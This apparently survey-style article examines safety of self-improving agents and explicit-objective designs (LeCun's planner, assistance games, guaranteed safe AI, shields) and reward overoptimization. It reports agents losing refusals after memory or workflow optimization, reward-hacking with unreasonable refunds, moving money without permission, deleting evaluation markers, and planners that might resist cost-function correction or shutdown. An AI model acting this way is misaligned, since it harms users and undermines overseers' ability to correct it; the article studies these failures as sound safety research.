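One agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that had worked. The other, built on Qwen2.5-72B, went through 20 rounds of AFlow, a method that searches for a better sequence of steps for the agent to follow. The last column of the table shows the effect of a simple countermeasure. The first agent was told to treat memories as reference material and decide independently, and the second was reminded to consider safety when combining answers.

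| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The memory contained advice about programming, not about harmful requests. The test compared an agent with that advice to an agent with none, so some of the drop might come from having any long block of coding instructions in the prompt. Users would still be affected, because agents with memory always have such text in their prompts.

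The workflow result has a clearer explanation. The optimized workflow generated three answers and had the model combine them or pick the best, but for a harmful request the most complete answer is often the most dangerous. In one case, the model chose code that really communicated with an attacker's server over code that only printed a simulation. The Darwin Gödel Machine developed a similar feature that makes several attempts and then chooses among them, though Zhang and colleagues report no harmful behaviour from their agents.

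Memory can also lead an agent to reward-hack user ratings. In a simulation of customer service, Shao and colleagues tested an agent every 10 rounds for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and then treated refunds as the way to get high ratings. It had overgeneralized from user approval without any optimizer updating its weights.

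Shao and colleagues found the same weakness with memories they wrote by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tended to copy whatever had earned good feedback before, at the expense of the user or the business. One medical agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The average unsafe rate across the models was 71.8% with the memories and zero without them. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material lowered the rate to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote the memories to be misleading, these rates measure how easily the models can be misled, not how often it would happen in use.

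The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. Agents made a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking an archive, then reused it where it could do damage, such as on an archive built to overwrite system files. On average, agents handled 65.5% of these second tasks unsafely. But some of the failures came from code that the models wrote badly from the start, and it is hard to say how much reuse added without a comparison with agents that write a new tool each time.

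### What can replace the KL penalty

A person can rank a figure, a robot's run or a program's output regardless of how it was produced. RLHF's KL penalty is harder to transfer because it needs output probabilities. Losing the penalty matters because it covers every possible reply, including those nobody thought to test.

Memory is a partial exception because the frozen model can compute the probability of the same reply with and without the stored notes in its prompt, so a developer could measure the KL divergence that the notes cause. Once tools or workflows change, the agent's output also depends on other code, and the model's probabilities no longer describe the whole system.

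A developer can still run the old and new versions many times and compare how often each kind of result occurs. Using only whether the agent refused, the memory experiment gives a divergence of

$$0.544 \ln\frac{0.544}{0.994} + 0.456 \ln\frac{0.456}{0.006} \approx 1.65 \text{ nats}$$

The same calculation for the workflow gives 0.27. Grouping outputs into categories can lower the KL divergence but not raise it, so these figures are lower bounds on the change. Although a large value is a reliable warning, a small one may mean that the categories missed what changed. The workflow agent has the smaller figure but is less safe than the other agent, because it refused so few requests to begin with.

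Limiting the size of each edit does not reliably limit the change in behaviour. Raising a refund limit from 50 to 5,000 adds only two characters to a program but multiplies the limit by 100. Akrour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks, where a small change to the weights could alter a robot's whole route. Small changes also add up, so if each edit may change the result on 2% of test cases, 20 successive edits could change 40% of them. A developer should therefore compare every version with the original and not just with its parent, as RLHF does with its fixed reference model.

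#### Tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine already rejects agents that can no longer edit code, and a developer could similarly reject agents that refuse fewer harmful requests. But repeated selection makes such a test less reliable. An agent that mishandles 3% of harmful requests has about a 5% chance of correctly handling all 100 requests in a test, so about four out of 80 such agents would pass by luck. It would help to test the final candidate on new cases and to keep test cases out of the logs that agents use to plan their next edit.

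#### Code review

Changes to code are easier to review than changes to weights because every edit leaves a readable record. The code changes plainly showed that the markers had been deleted. The harmful workflow would have been much harder to spot, because each step was reasonable and the danger came from the final step's selection criterion.

Language model reviewers may not be enough. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best model refused only 7.28% of the time, and an explicit instruction to check for safety raised this to 69.0%. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better, but an agent reviewing its own edits could also miss the same problems it missed when making them.

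#### Limits on what the agent can edit

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits, and the agents could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The marker code should have had the same protection. The agents were told to leave it alone, but nothing stopped them from editing it. If the logging had run outside the agent's own code, the agent could not have deleted the markers, although it might have found another weakness.

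Developers have an incentive to loosen such limits, because a fixed part can't improve. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that make the procedure for modifying the agent editable too. Zhang and colleagues list an editable search process as future work. They also suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable, with the power to evaluate and halt the rest.

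## Systems that are given an explicit objective to pursue

Zhang and colleagues suggest giving self-modifying agents one fixed part that evaluates the rest. A designer can take this further by writing down what a system should achieve, fixing that description in place, and having the system consult it whenever it chooses an action.

An explicit objective is specified outside training. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model is used during training. The developer could delete it before release without changing the chatbot's replies, because its influence is already in the weights. Deep Blue, by contrast, needed its evaluation function to choose a move. One way to tell the two cases apart is to change the objective and see whether the behaviour changes without further training.

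Whether an objective is a run-time objective or only a training signal depends on when the system uses it, not on where it came from. A reward model trained by gradient descent on human comparisons becomes a run-time objective if best-of-n sampling uses it to pick each reply, while a handwritten formula is only a training signal if the system never uses it after training.

A system that directly uses an explicit objective doesn't have to learn a goal from training, which removes one way inner misalignment can arise. How much safer this makes the system depends on how the rest of it uses the objective.

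### LeCun's planner

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a well-known design of this type, an agent built from separate modules. It is a position paper and doesn't report results from a working system.

The central module is a world model, which predicts how the state of the world would change if the agent took a given action. A cost module then rates each predicted state with a single number, which is high for bad states. To act, the agent goes through seven steps:

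1. Perceive: turn the sensor readings into a description of the current state, and record its cost.
2. Propose: suggest a sequence of actions.
3. Simulate: use the world model to predict the states that would follow.
4. Evaluate: add up the costs of those states.
5. Plan: change the actions to lower the total, repeating steps 2 to 5 as needed.
6. Act: carry out the first action or first few, then start again from what the sensors now show.
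7. Remember: store the states and their costs.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, TC_j(s)$$

The IC terms are intrinsic costs, which the designer writes and the system can't learn or change. LeCun's examples include damage to a robot's body, a low battery, handling dangerous tools, and the sight of people in pain. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary from his employer at the time, adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The TC terms belong to a trainable critic, which learns from the stored states to predict later intrinsic costs. For example, a battery at 20% may not incur an intrinsic cost yet, but the critic can learn that an empty battery often follows. The weights u and v set how much each term counts, and another module, the configurator, adjusts them to suit the task.

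Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel in an office building. Its task cost is the delivery time in minutes, and a guardrail cost adds 1 for each person it passes within arm's reach.

| Route | Task cost | Guardrail cost | Total with guardrail weight 1 | Total with guardrail weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Basement | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The robot takes the basement with a weight of 1 and the lobby with a weight of 0.5, and changing the weight does not require retraining it.

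This design still uses gradient descent. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, and the world model and critic learn from data in the usual way. V-JEPA 2, one of his more recent world models, learned from a million hours of video. Planning can also use derivatives, but to adjust the proposed actions rather than the weights. When the cost is discontinuous or the actions are discrete, LeCun suggests gradient-free methods such as tree search. The design differs from RLHF because people's preferences enter through a cost that the planner uses, whatever method trained the other parts.

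### The claim about guardrails

In a 2024 slide deck, LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". He objects that fine-tuning covers only the questions developers thought to include. In *Learning Abstractions*, a 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss the long tail of other prompts, on which a model that seemed clever can suddenly produce nonsense. A planner would instead check each new plan against its guardrails, including plans for situations absent from training.

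LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a start-up that is developing world models for planning. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), a set of slides for an April lecture at Brown University, applies the guardrail costs at every predicted step and the task cost to the final state. Plans can have several levels, each with its own guardrails. For example, a trip from New York to Paris includes getting to the airport, which in turn includes hailing a taxi. LeCun also advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, and to use it only to correct the world model or critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted.

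AMI Labs' home page, *Real World. Real Intelligence*, promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails" and lists industrial process control, robotics and healthcare among the intended uses. "Subject to" suggests a limit that no plan may break. LeCun's 2022 formula instead adds weighted costs, so a plan that breaks a rule can still be chosen if the alternatives score worse overall. If the basement route took 8 minutes, the delivery robot would go through the lobby even with a guardrail weight of 1. A hard limit would forbid the lobby whatever the delay, but a robot with no permitted route would then need a safe way to stop.

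The robot demonstrations in the 2026 slides choose actions that bring the predicted state close to a target state. Guardrail costs appear in the diagrams of the proposed architecture. The case for their safety is therefore still mostly an argument, and it needs four premises:

- The system really does minimize the stated cost.
- The cost captures what people want.
- The system's predictions hold for the plans its search turns up.
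- The system cannot change the cost.

### Does the planner minimize the stated cost?

In LeCun's own design, the agent can sometimes act without using its world model or the cost. Planning is slow, and the agent's single world model can handle only one task at a time, so the agent also trains a fast policy network to imitate the results of planning. This network goes straight from the current state to an action. For those actions, the guardrail is again only a training signal, and the network may have learned something that merely resembles it.

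A designer could run each action from the fast network through the world model and the guardrails before the system carries it out. Checking one action takes far less computation than searching for the best plan. LeCun also allows planning to start from the fast network's output, so the objective would still affect the choice of action.

Search can also fail. LeCun points out in the conversation with Manyika that most interesting search problems are intractable. For example, a salesman with 20 cities to visit has about 60 million billion possible round trips. This is less of a problem for guardrails than for tasks, since a robot that misses the fastest route only loses time. A safe planner only has to find a plan that passes the checks, even if it isn't the best one.

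The critic causes a deeper difficulty because its estimates are learned. If the robot simulates 10 steps ahead and the harm would come after 1,000, the intrinsic cost is never computed for the harmful state, so only the critic's estimate can lead the robot to reject the plan.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, thinks the learned part largely determines what such a system wants. He argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that most of the human brain learns from scratch during life, while a smaller part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supplies innate drives. This innate part plays much the same role as LeCun's intrinsic cost. But people don't simply pursue whatever would trigger it most strongly. Heroin would, yet most people who have never taken it don't crave it, because the learned part of their brain has not learned to associate any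 plan with that reward. On this account, a hard-wired reward is largely a lifelong training signal, and the system pursues what its critic has learned to predict will be rewarded.

This weakens the contrast with RLHF but does not eliminate it. The intrinsic cost still rates the near future directly, and developers know which part of the system is the critic. Byrnes (2023) suggests in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that if people could interpret a trained critic well enough, they could directly compare its motivations with the designer's intentions. The intrinsic cost would then not have to be perfect.

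### Does the cost capture what people want?

Byrnes mainly objects that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. LeCun's 2022 examples of drives include hunger, pain and curiosity. An agent that dislikes an empty battery has a reason to stop people from refusing to recharge it, and the other two drives create similar reasons to gain control. Leaving these drives out would not solve the problem, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from staying switched on and having more resources.

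Byrnes's argument needs only a goal that more control would help to achieve and a planner good enough to work this out. It does not assume a desire to dominate, so it is compatible with LeCun's long-standing and probably correct claim that intelligence does not by itself create one. The argument is much weaker for a machine that can choose from only a few kinds of action, such as opening and closing valves.

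LeCun also proposes social drives, such as enjoying human company and praise and finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes tries to work out how one would build them:

1. Record what the robot sees and hears.
2. Have people rate each video frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether a human is praising the robot and whether anyone nearby is in pain.
3. Train a network to predict a weighted average of the ratings, with pain counting against the total.
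4. Freeze the network and put it in the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes then imagines a robot that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin drips, so that they thank it over and over. The frozen network might score this scene nearly perfectly. He claims that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to rule out plans like this, though he doesn't claim that a robot would end up with this one.

Humans are some evidence that a good intrinsic cost exists, since innate drives help make many of them kind. Byrnes often makes this argument but doesn't consider it conclusive, because kindness may also require a human body and upbringing. He therefore wants researchers to solve the problem before they make the rest of the architecture work. His later posts include *We Need a Field of Reward Function Design*, from December 2025, so he evidently did not think anyone had solved it by then.

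Digital Watch's conference summary, *Steering the future of AI*, reports that LeCun expects built-in guardrails to make AI safe by construction and compares the task to making aircraft safe. The comparison fits some of AMI Labs' intended uses well, such as industrial control, where guardrails can limit temperature and pressure because sensors measure both. But no instrument measures whether an assistant has manipulated someone, so a guardrail against manipulation would have to rely on a learned judgement like the one in Byrnes's example.

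In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked LeCun about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July. LeCun blamed badly designed sandboxes and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". If so, they did damage while faithfully pursuing their assigned goal, and making them pursue it more reliably would not have helped. A guardrail against breaking into other people's computers might have helped, if someone had thought to include it.

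### Do the predictions hold where the search goes?

A planner considers many plans and picks one with a low predicted cost. If the predicted cost of some strange plan is far too low, the search is likely to find that plan. The next section covers how proxies fail under this kind of search.

Byrnes identifies two parts of LeCun's design that could fail in unfamiliar situations. The frozen network that recognises human happiness may misclassify scenes unlike the ones people rated. In his example, an agent discovers that videos of happy people activate the network, starts making its own, and finds that certain odd textures activate it even more strongly. The critic may also wrongly evaluate plans unlike anything in the agent's past, such as plans that depend on something not yet invented.

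A commenter on his post replied that the intrinsic cost would take as input the world model's description of a scene rather than the raw pixels, so tricks with textures might not work. Byrnes accepts that this could reduce the first problem but thinks it makes the rating harder, because people would have to judge internal descriptions they may not understand. If the agent detects that someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right rating depends on which of these facts the description represents.

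Another remedy is to penalise plans that are unlike the agent's past experience. Byrnes sees some promise in this but says the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research. The penalty hinders an agent much less in a warehouse, where most days are alike, than in a laboratory.

LeCun's design offers some protection against smaller errors, because the agent carries out only the first few actions of a plan before it observes the world again and replans. This doesn't help if one of those actions can't be undone. He also expects future systems to estimate how reliable their predictions are, which would let a guardrail reject plans with uncertain results. But in the conversation with Manyika, he says that a system unsure what an action will do should take it, observe the result and correct its model, which he calls a form of curiosity. These two responses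 to uncertainty are compatible only if the system explores where mistakes do little harm, so it would also need a reliable way to recognise such places.

### Can the system change the cost?

LeCun says that the intrinsic cost must not be changed by learning or outside modification, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. In his formula, though, only the functions IC are fixed. The configurator sets the weights u, so it can lower the weight on a guardrail without changing the guardrail itself. A simple remedy is to fix the guardrail weights too, so that the configurator cannot change them.

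It is harder to keep the meaning of the cost's inputs fixed. Suppose a guardrail uses the seventeenth number in the world model's description of a scene, which happens to track the distance to the nearest person. After more training, that number might track the brightness of the room instead. The guardrail's code would be unchanged, but it would no longer protect anyone. Byrnes raises this conflict between a fixed cost and a world model that keeps learning.

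One commenter in the discussion treats immutability as a matter of degree. Developers could stop the world model from learning while a version is in use, then retest it together with the cost before releasing the next version. The commenter thinks the most abstract parts might have to stay the same for five years so that people could keep up with the changes. Freezing the world model gives up some of the quick adaptation LeCun wants from it. The same discussion led to a post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, which suggests changes to the architecture.

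An agent can also leave its cost function alone and interfere with the equipment around it, as the coding agent in the previous section did when it deleted the markers its score depended on. Hardware that the agent can't reach would make this harder. However, a successful planner also has a reason to protect its cost function, since a future version with a different one would no longer pursue the current objective. It may therefore resist developers who have found a mistake and want to correct it. Developers need a cost function that the agent can't change and won't resist them changing, and making it immutable meets only the first requirement.

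### Leaving the objective uncertain

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes an assistance game, in which a person and a robot share a payoff but only the person knows what it is. The robot begins with a probability for each possible objective and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about which one is correct.

In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

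Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. If she makes only what she likes best, the robot sees two staples and makes 90 more, for a total value of 46.9. She does better to make one of each, because a robot that understands the game can then infer that she has no strong preference. It then makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. Making one of each is her best strategy whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. So a person's behaviour is more useful as evidence of her preferences when she knows that the robot is learning from it.

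*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) analyses how uncertainty can also give a robot a reason to let people switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and waits, a person who knows the true value will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so waiting is worth 6 on average. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should wait unless she is wrong more than 40% of the time.

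This reason disappears as the robot becomes certain, because a robot that has learned all it can from people gains nothing by consulting them. That is harmless only if it learned the right thing. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that a robot with a mistaken prior or a mistaken model of the person may ignore an instruction to shut down. A designer can reduce the danger by giving some probability to a very wide range of objectives, but still has to specify how human behaviour relates to human preferences, and that assumption has to be right.

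For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there were more than 10^400 possible goals. The assistant, which combines neural networks with tree search, reduced the number of actions people needed to take. Its networks learn by gradient descent, but the system also accounts for uncertainty about the goal when it chooses actions.

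### Proving that a plan is acceptable

Guaranteed safe AI keeps an explicit objective and also requires proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate might show that the probability of a given kind of accident is below some limit.

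The verifier checks the finished system, so in principle it doesn't matter whether gradient descent, evolution or a programmer produced it. In practice, it is much easier to prove things about a short program than about a network with billions of weights. The framework therefore allows a powerful but untrusted AI to write a simpler controller, which the verifier then checks.

A proof covers only the events that the world model includes. If the certified chance of harm is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model omits something important, most of the remaining risk lies outside the proof. Supporters answer that the world model can be deliberately pessimistic, and that a monitor can switch control to a simple backup system when observations stop matching the predictions. These measures seem workable for a power grid but are harder to imagine for an assistant that talks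 to people, because the world model would have to describe how people respond to the assistant.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency made the largest public investment in the idea, setting aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed. Formal proof already works for some well-defined software, such as the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification. No developer has published a comparable certificate for a general-purpose AI agent, and the framework is still mainly a research programme.

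### A predictor without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio would rather build a system that doesn't pursue an objective in the world. Bengio and colleagues (2025) call it Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part proposes theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system should consider every plausible theory, not just the most likely one.

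This matters when the system judges whether someone else's action is safe. Suppose three theories of how the world works assign different risks to the same action:

| Probability that the theory is true | Risk of harm if it is true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% |

The risk is 0.1% under the most likely theory, but it averages about 1.2% across all three. A guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would stop the action because of a theory that is probably false.

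The threshold and the definition of harm remain explicit, and people can change both without retraining the predictor. But the predictor has to be honest and well calibrated. An agent that checks thousands of possible actions with the predictor may also find one whose risk the predictor underestimates. LeCun's planner has the same problem with its own predictions.

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, in 2025 to develop the approach, but the complete Scientist AI system is still a proposal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he says he could have explained the idea better, because he had concentrated on safe predictors when market demand was for agents. For the short term, he proposes using a non-agentic predictor to improve the monitors that companies already place around agents they don't fully trust. This would change current practice less than replacing those agents, and developers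 could test it sooner.

### Written policies and shields

Some systems already take a written objective at run time, though usually a narrow one. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight language models that classify content. A developer supplies a policy in ordinary language along with the content to check, and the model determines whether the content breaks the policy. If a games forum decides to allow discussion of cheating but ban the sale of cheating software, it can edit the policy and apply it to the next message.

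The policy is outside training, but the model's ability to read it comes from pretraining and further tuning, so the model may make mistakes that nobody would find by reading the policy. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better on complicated risks. The model only classifies content, and another program determines what to do with the result.

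A shield gives a stronger guarantee for a narrower rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) starts with a rule in formal logic and a simplified model of the environment. An algorithm uses these to compute which actions could lead to a state where breaking the rule is unavoidable. The shield either offers the learner only the safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

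The shield must block actions that could lead to a violation later, as well as those that would break the rule immediately. Suppose a tank has a capacity of 100 litres and must never overflow. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 6 litres could enter before the valve can be closed, so the shield must prevent it from opening when the tank contains more than 94 litres.

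Because the shield works on actions, the system behind it can use policy gradients, evolution strategies or no learning at all. The shield can also operate during training, when a learner is most likely to try something dangerous. Its guarantee holds only if the simplified model covers everything the environment can do. If the valve sometimes sticks and the model doesn't include that, the tank can still overflow.

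## How a written objective holds up under strong search

A shield only blocks actions that could break one rule, whereas most written objectives score every option so that the system can choose the best. The score is usually a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Picking the highest score favours good options but also options that the proxy overrates, even if nothing in the system has been trained.

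Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning option has a proxy score of about 3.5. Its true value is about 1.8, because half of its score comes from error. Someone who could see the true values would pick an option worth about 2.5.

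If V is the true value, X the error and U their sum, the expected value of an option with score u is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

With this kind of error, searching harder does find better options, but the proxy score rises more than the true value. The highest-scoring of 10,000 options has a proxy score of about 5.4 and a true value of about 2.7.

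### When errors can be extreme

Extreme errors can eliminate the benefit. The table compares normally distributed errors with errors that exceed any large number x with probability 1/x². The true values are normally distributed in both cases.

| Options chosen by proxy score | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, extreme errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
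| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.02 |

With the extreme errors, an option needs a score of about 10 to reach the top 1%. True values almost never get near 10, so nearly all of these options got there because of a large error, and their true values are close to random.

Distributions like this one, whose extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, are called heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that when the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the required score eventually brings the average true value back to where it started. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

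RLHF's KL penalty doesn't prevent this. With the errors in the table, a policy could raise the probability of errors above 1,000 from one in a million to 1%. That would add about 20 points to its average score, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.08 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 would also add about 20 points, with a divergence of 0.00015 nats. A policy can therefore get a huge reward while behaving almost exactly like the reference model and being no more useful.

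Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scored too highly. A policy that produced the best of these sequences 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward and add about 13 nats of KL divergence, so the KL penalty would discourage it. This is reassuring about those reward models, but light-tailed scores don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the errors are probably not independent of quality.

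A written objective that counts money or views may hold up worse under strong search, because these quantities often have heavy tails. Capping the score would stop a few extreme values from dominating the average. But with a cap of 10 in the example above, the top 1 in 100 options would all tie, and their average value would still be only 0.2.

### How real reward models fail

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimized against each proxy with either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and checked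 the results with the gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would come at about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

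Independent normal errors like those in the opening example could not have caused the decline, because with them the true value always rises with the score. So the proxies' errors must have had a different distribution or depended on the replies, for instance by being larger for unusual ones.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. But when Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn this could depend on their settings. Selection and gradient-based training exploited the same reward models in broadly similar ways. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning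 formula also fits methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

More preference data delays the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in true reward:

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

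Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. Even with p = 1, increasing M from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 24%. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise the limit. The proof assumes independent, normally distributed true rewards, but it holds for any optimizer and any way of learning from the comparisons.

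In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the results closely matched the predicted dependence on M. As in the older work, a model supplied the preferences, so the results don't reflect many of the ways people are inconsistent.

### Reward hacking without any training

A small error at the top of a ranking can ruin best-of-n sampling. Suppose a proxy ranks replies perfectly, except that the 5% it ranks highest are worthless. Every other reply has a value equal to its position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 0.95 just below the worthless replies.

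| Number of draws | Average position of the chosen reply | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The best of 50 draws lands in the bad 5% 92% of the time, compared with 5% for a single draw. The peak comes at four draws, where the KL divergence, the usual measure of distance, is only 0.64 nats and so is a weak warning sign.

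Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that as n, the number of replies drawn, grows, the true reward either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, from rising to falling or the reverse. In one test they used 60,000 replies to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5%. Soft best-of-n, which chooses randomly but favours high scores, achieved a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

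They also provide a method for finding the turning point, which needs true scores for a sample of replies, perhaps from people or a more expensive model. This is practical for a chatbot that answers similar questions every day. It is less useful for a planner working on a new problem, because nobody has true scores for plans it hasn't found yet.

#### Feedback loops

A system can also exploit a score by acting, seeing what happens and trying again. Pan and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a language model rewrote social media posts to attract more engagement, with its earlier posts in the prompt. Engagement and toxicity both rose. In another example, an agent that didn't have enough money to pay a bill responded to the error message by moving money without permission.

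The weights stayed the same in these cases. Each round of feedback was a search step, so a test with a single question and answer would have missed the problem. The customer service agent described earlier, which learned to give unreasonable refunds, followed the same pattern through its memory.

### Planners that exploit their own predictions

An objective can be correct and still fail if the system wrongly predicts which plans achieve it. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this failure in planners that use learned world models, as LeCun's design does. Most of the tasks were simple, such as moving through a door between two rooms or placing a cube with a robot arm. The planners' objective was to minimize the distance between the predicted final state and an image of the goal.

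The main planner, called the cross-entropy method, uses no gradients. It samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats. Tian and colleagues carried out its plan in a simulator after every round. With a world model called DINO-WM on a task called Wall, the results were:

| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
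|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The predicted cost kept falling even as the plans got worse. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that the planner had solved at some point in the first 30 rounds. Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost at most 8%. So longer search does not always cause serious harm, but nobody could tell from the predictions when it had. On Wall, the predicted cost distinguished failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

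Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped on Wall but slightly lowered success on two other tasks. A more effective fix used a small network to estimate which actions would lead from one predicted state to another, and penalised plans whose actions didn't match the estimate. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in the reported tests. The errors on Wall came largely from incorrect position labels in the training data, and a world model fine-tuned on corrected labels reached 82% success.

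In these experiments the planners only failed at their tasks, but a guardrail that relies on the same predictions could approve a route because the world model mispredicted where a person would be. Replanning after a few actions helps but may not solve the problem. On the cube task, a planner that replanned succeeded only 70% of the time, and the extra check raised this to 81%.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. It defines a world model as exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another when the other is actually better. If the planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, exploitability is unavoidable unless the model ranks all of them correctly or treats them all as equal. The theorem does not establish how much worse the wrongly preferred policy is, or whether a planner would find it. The paper also derives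 a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee holds, which supports planning only a short way ahead when predictions are poor.

### How much a designer would have to specify

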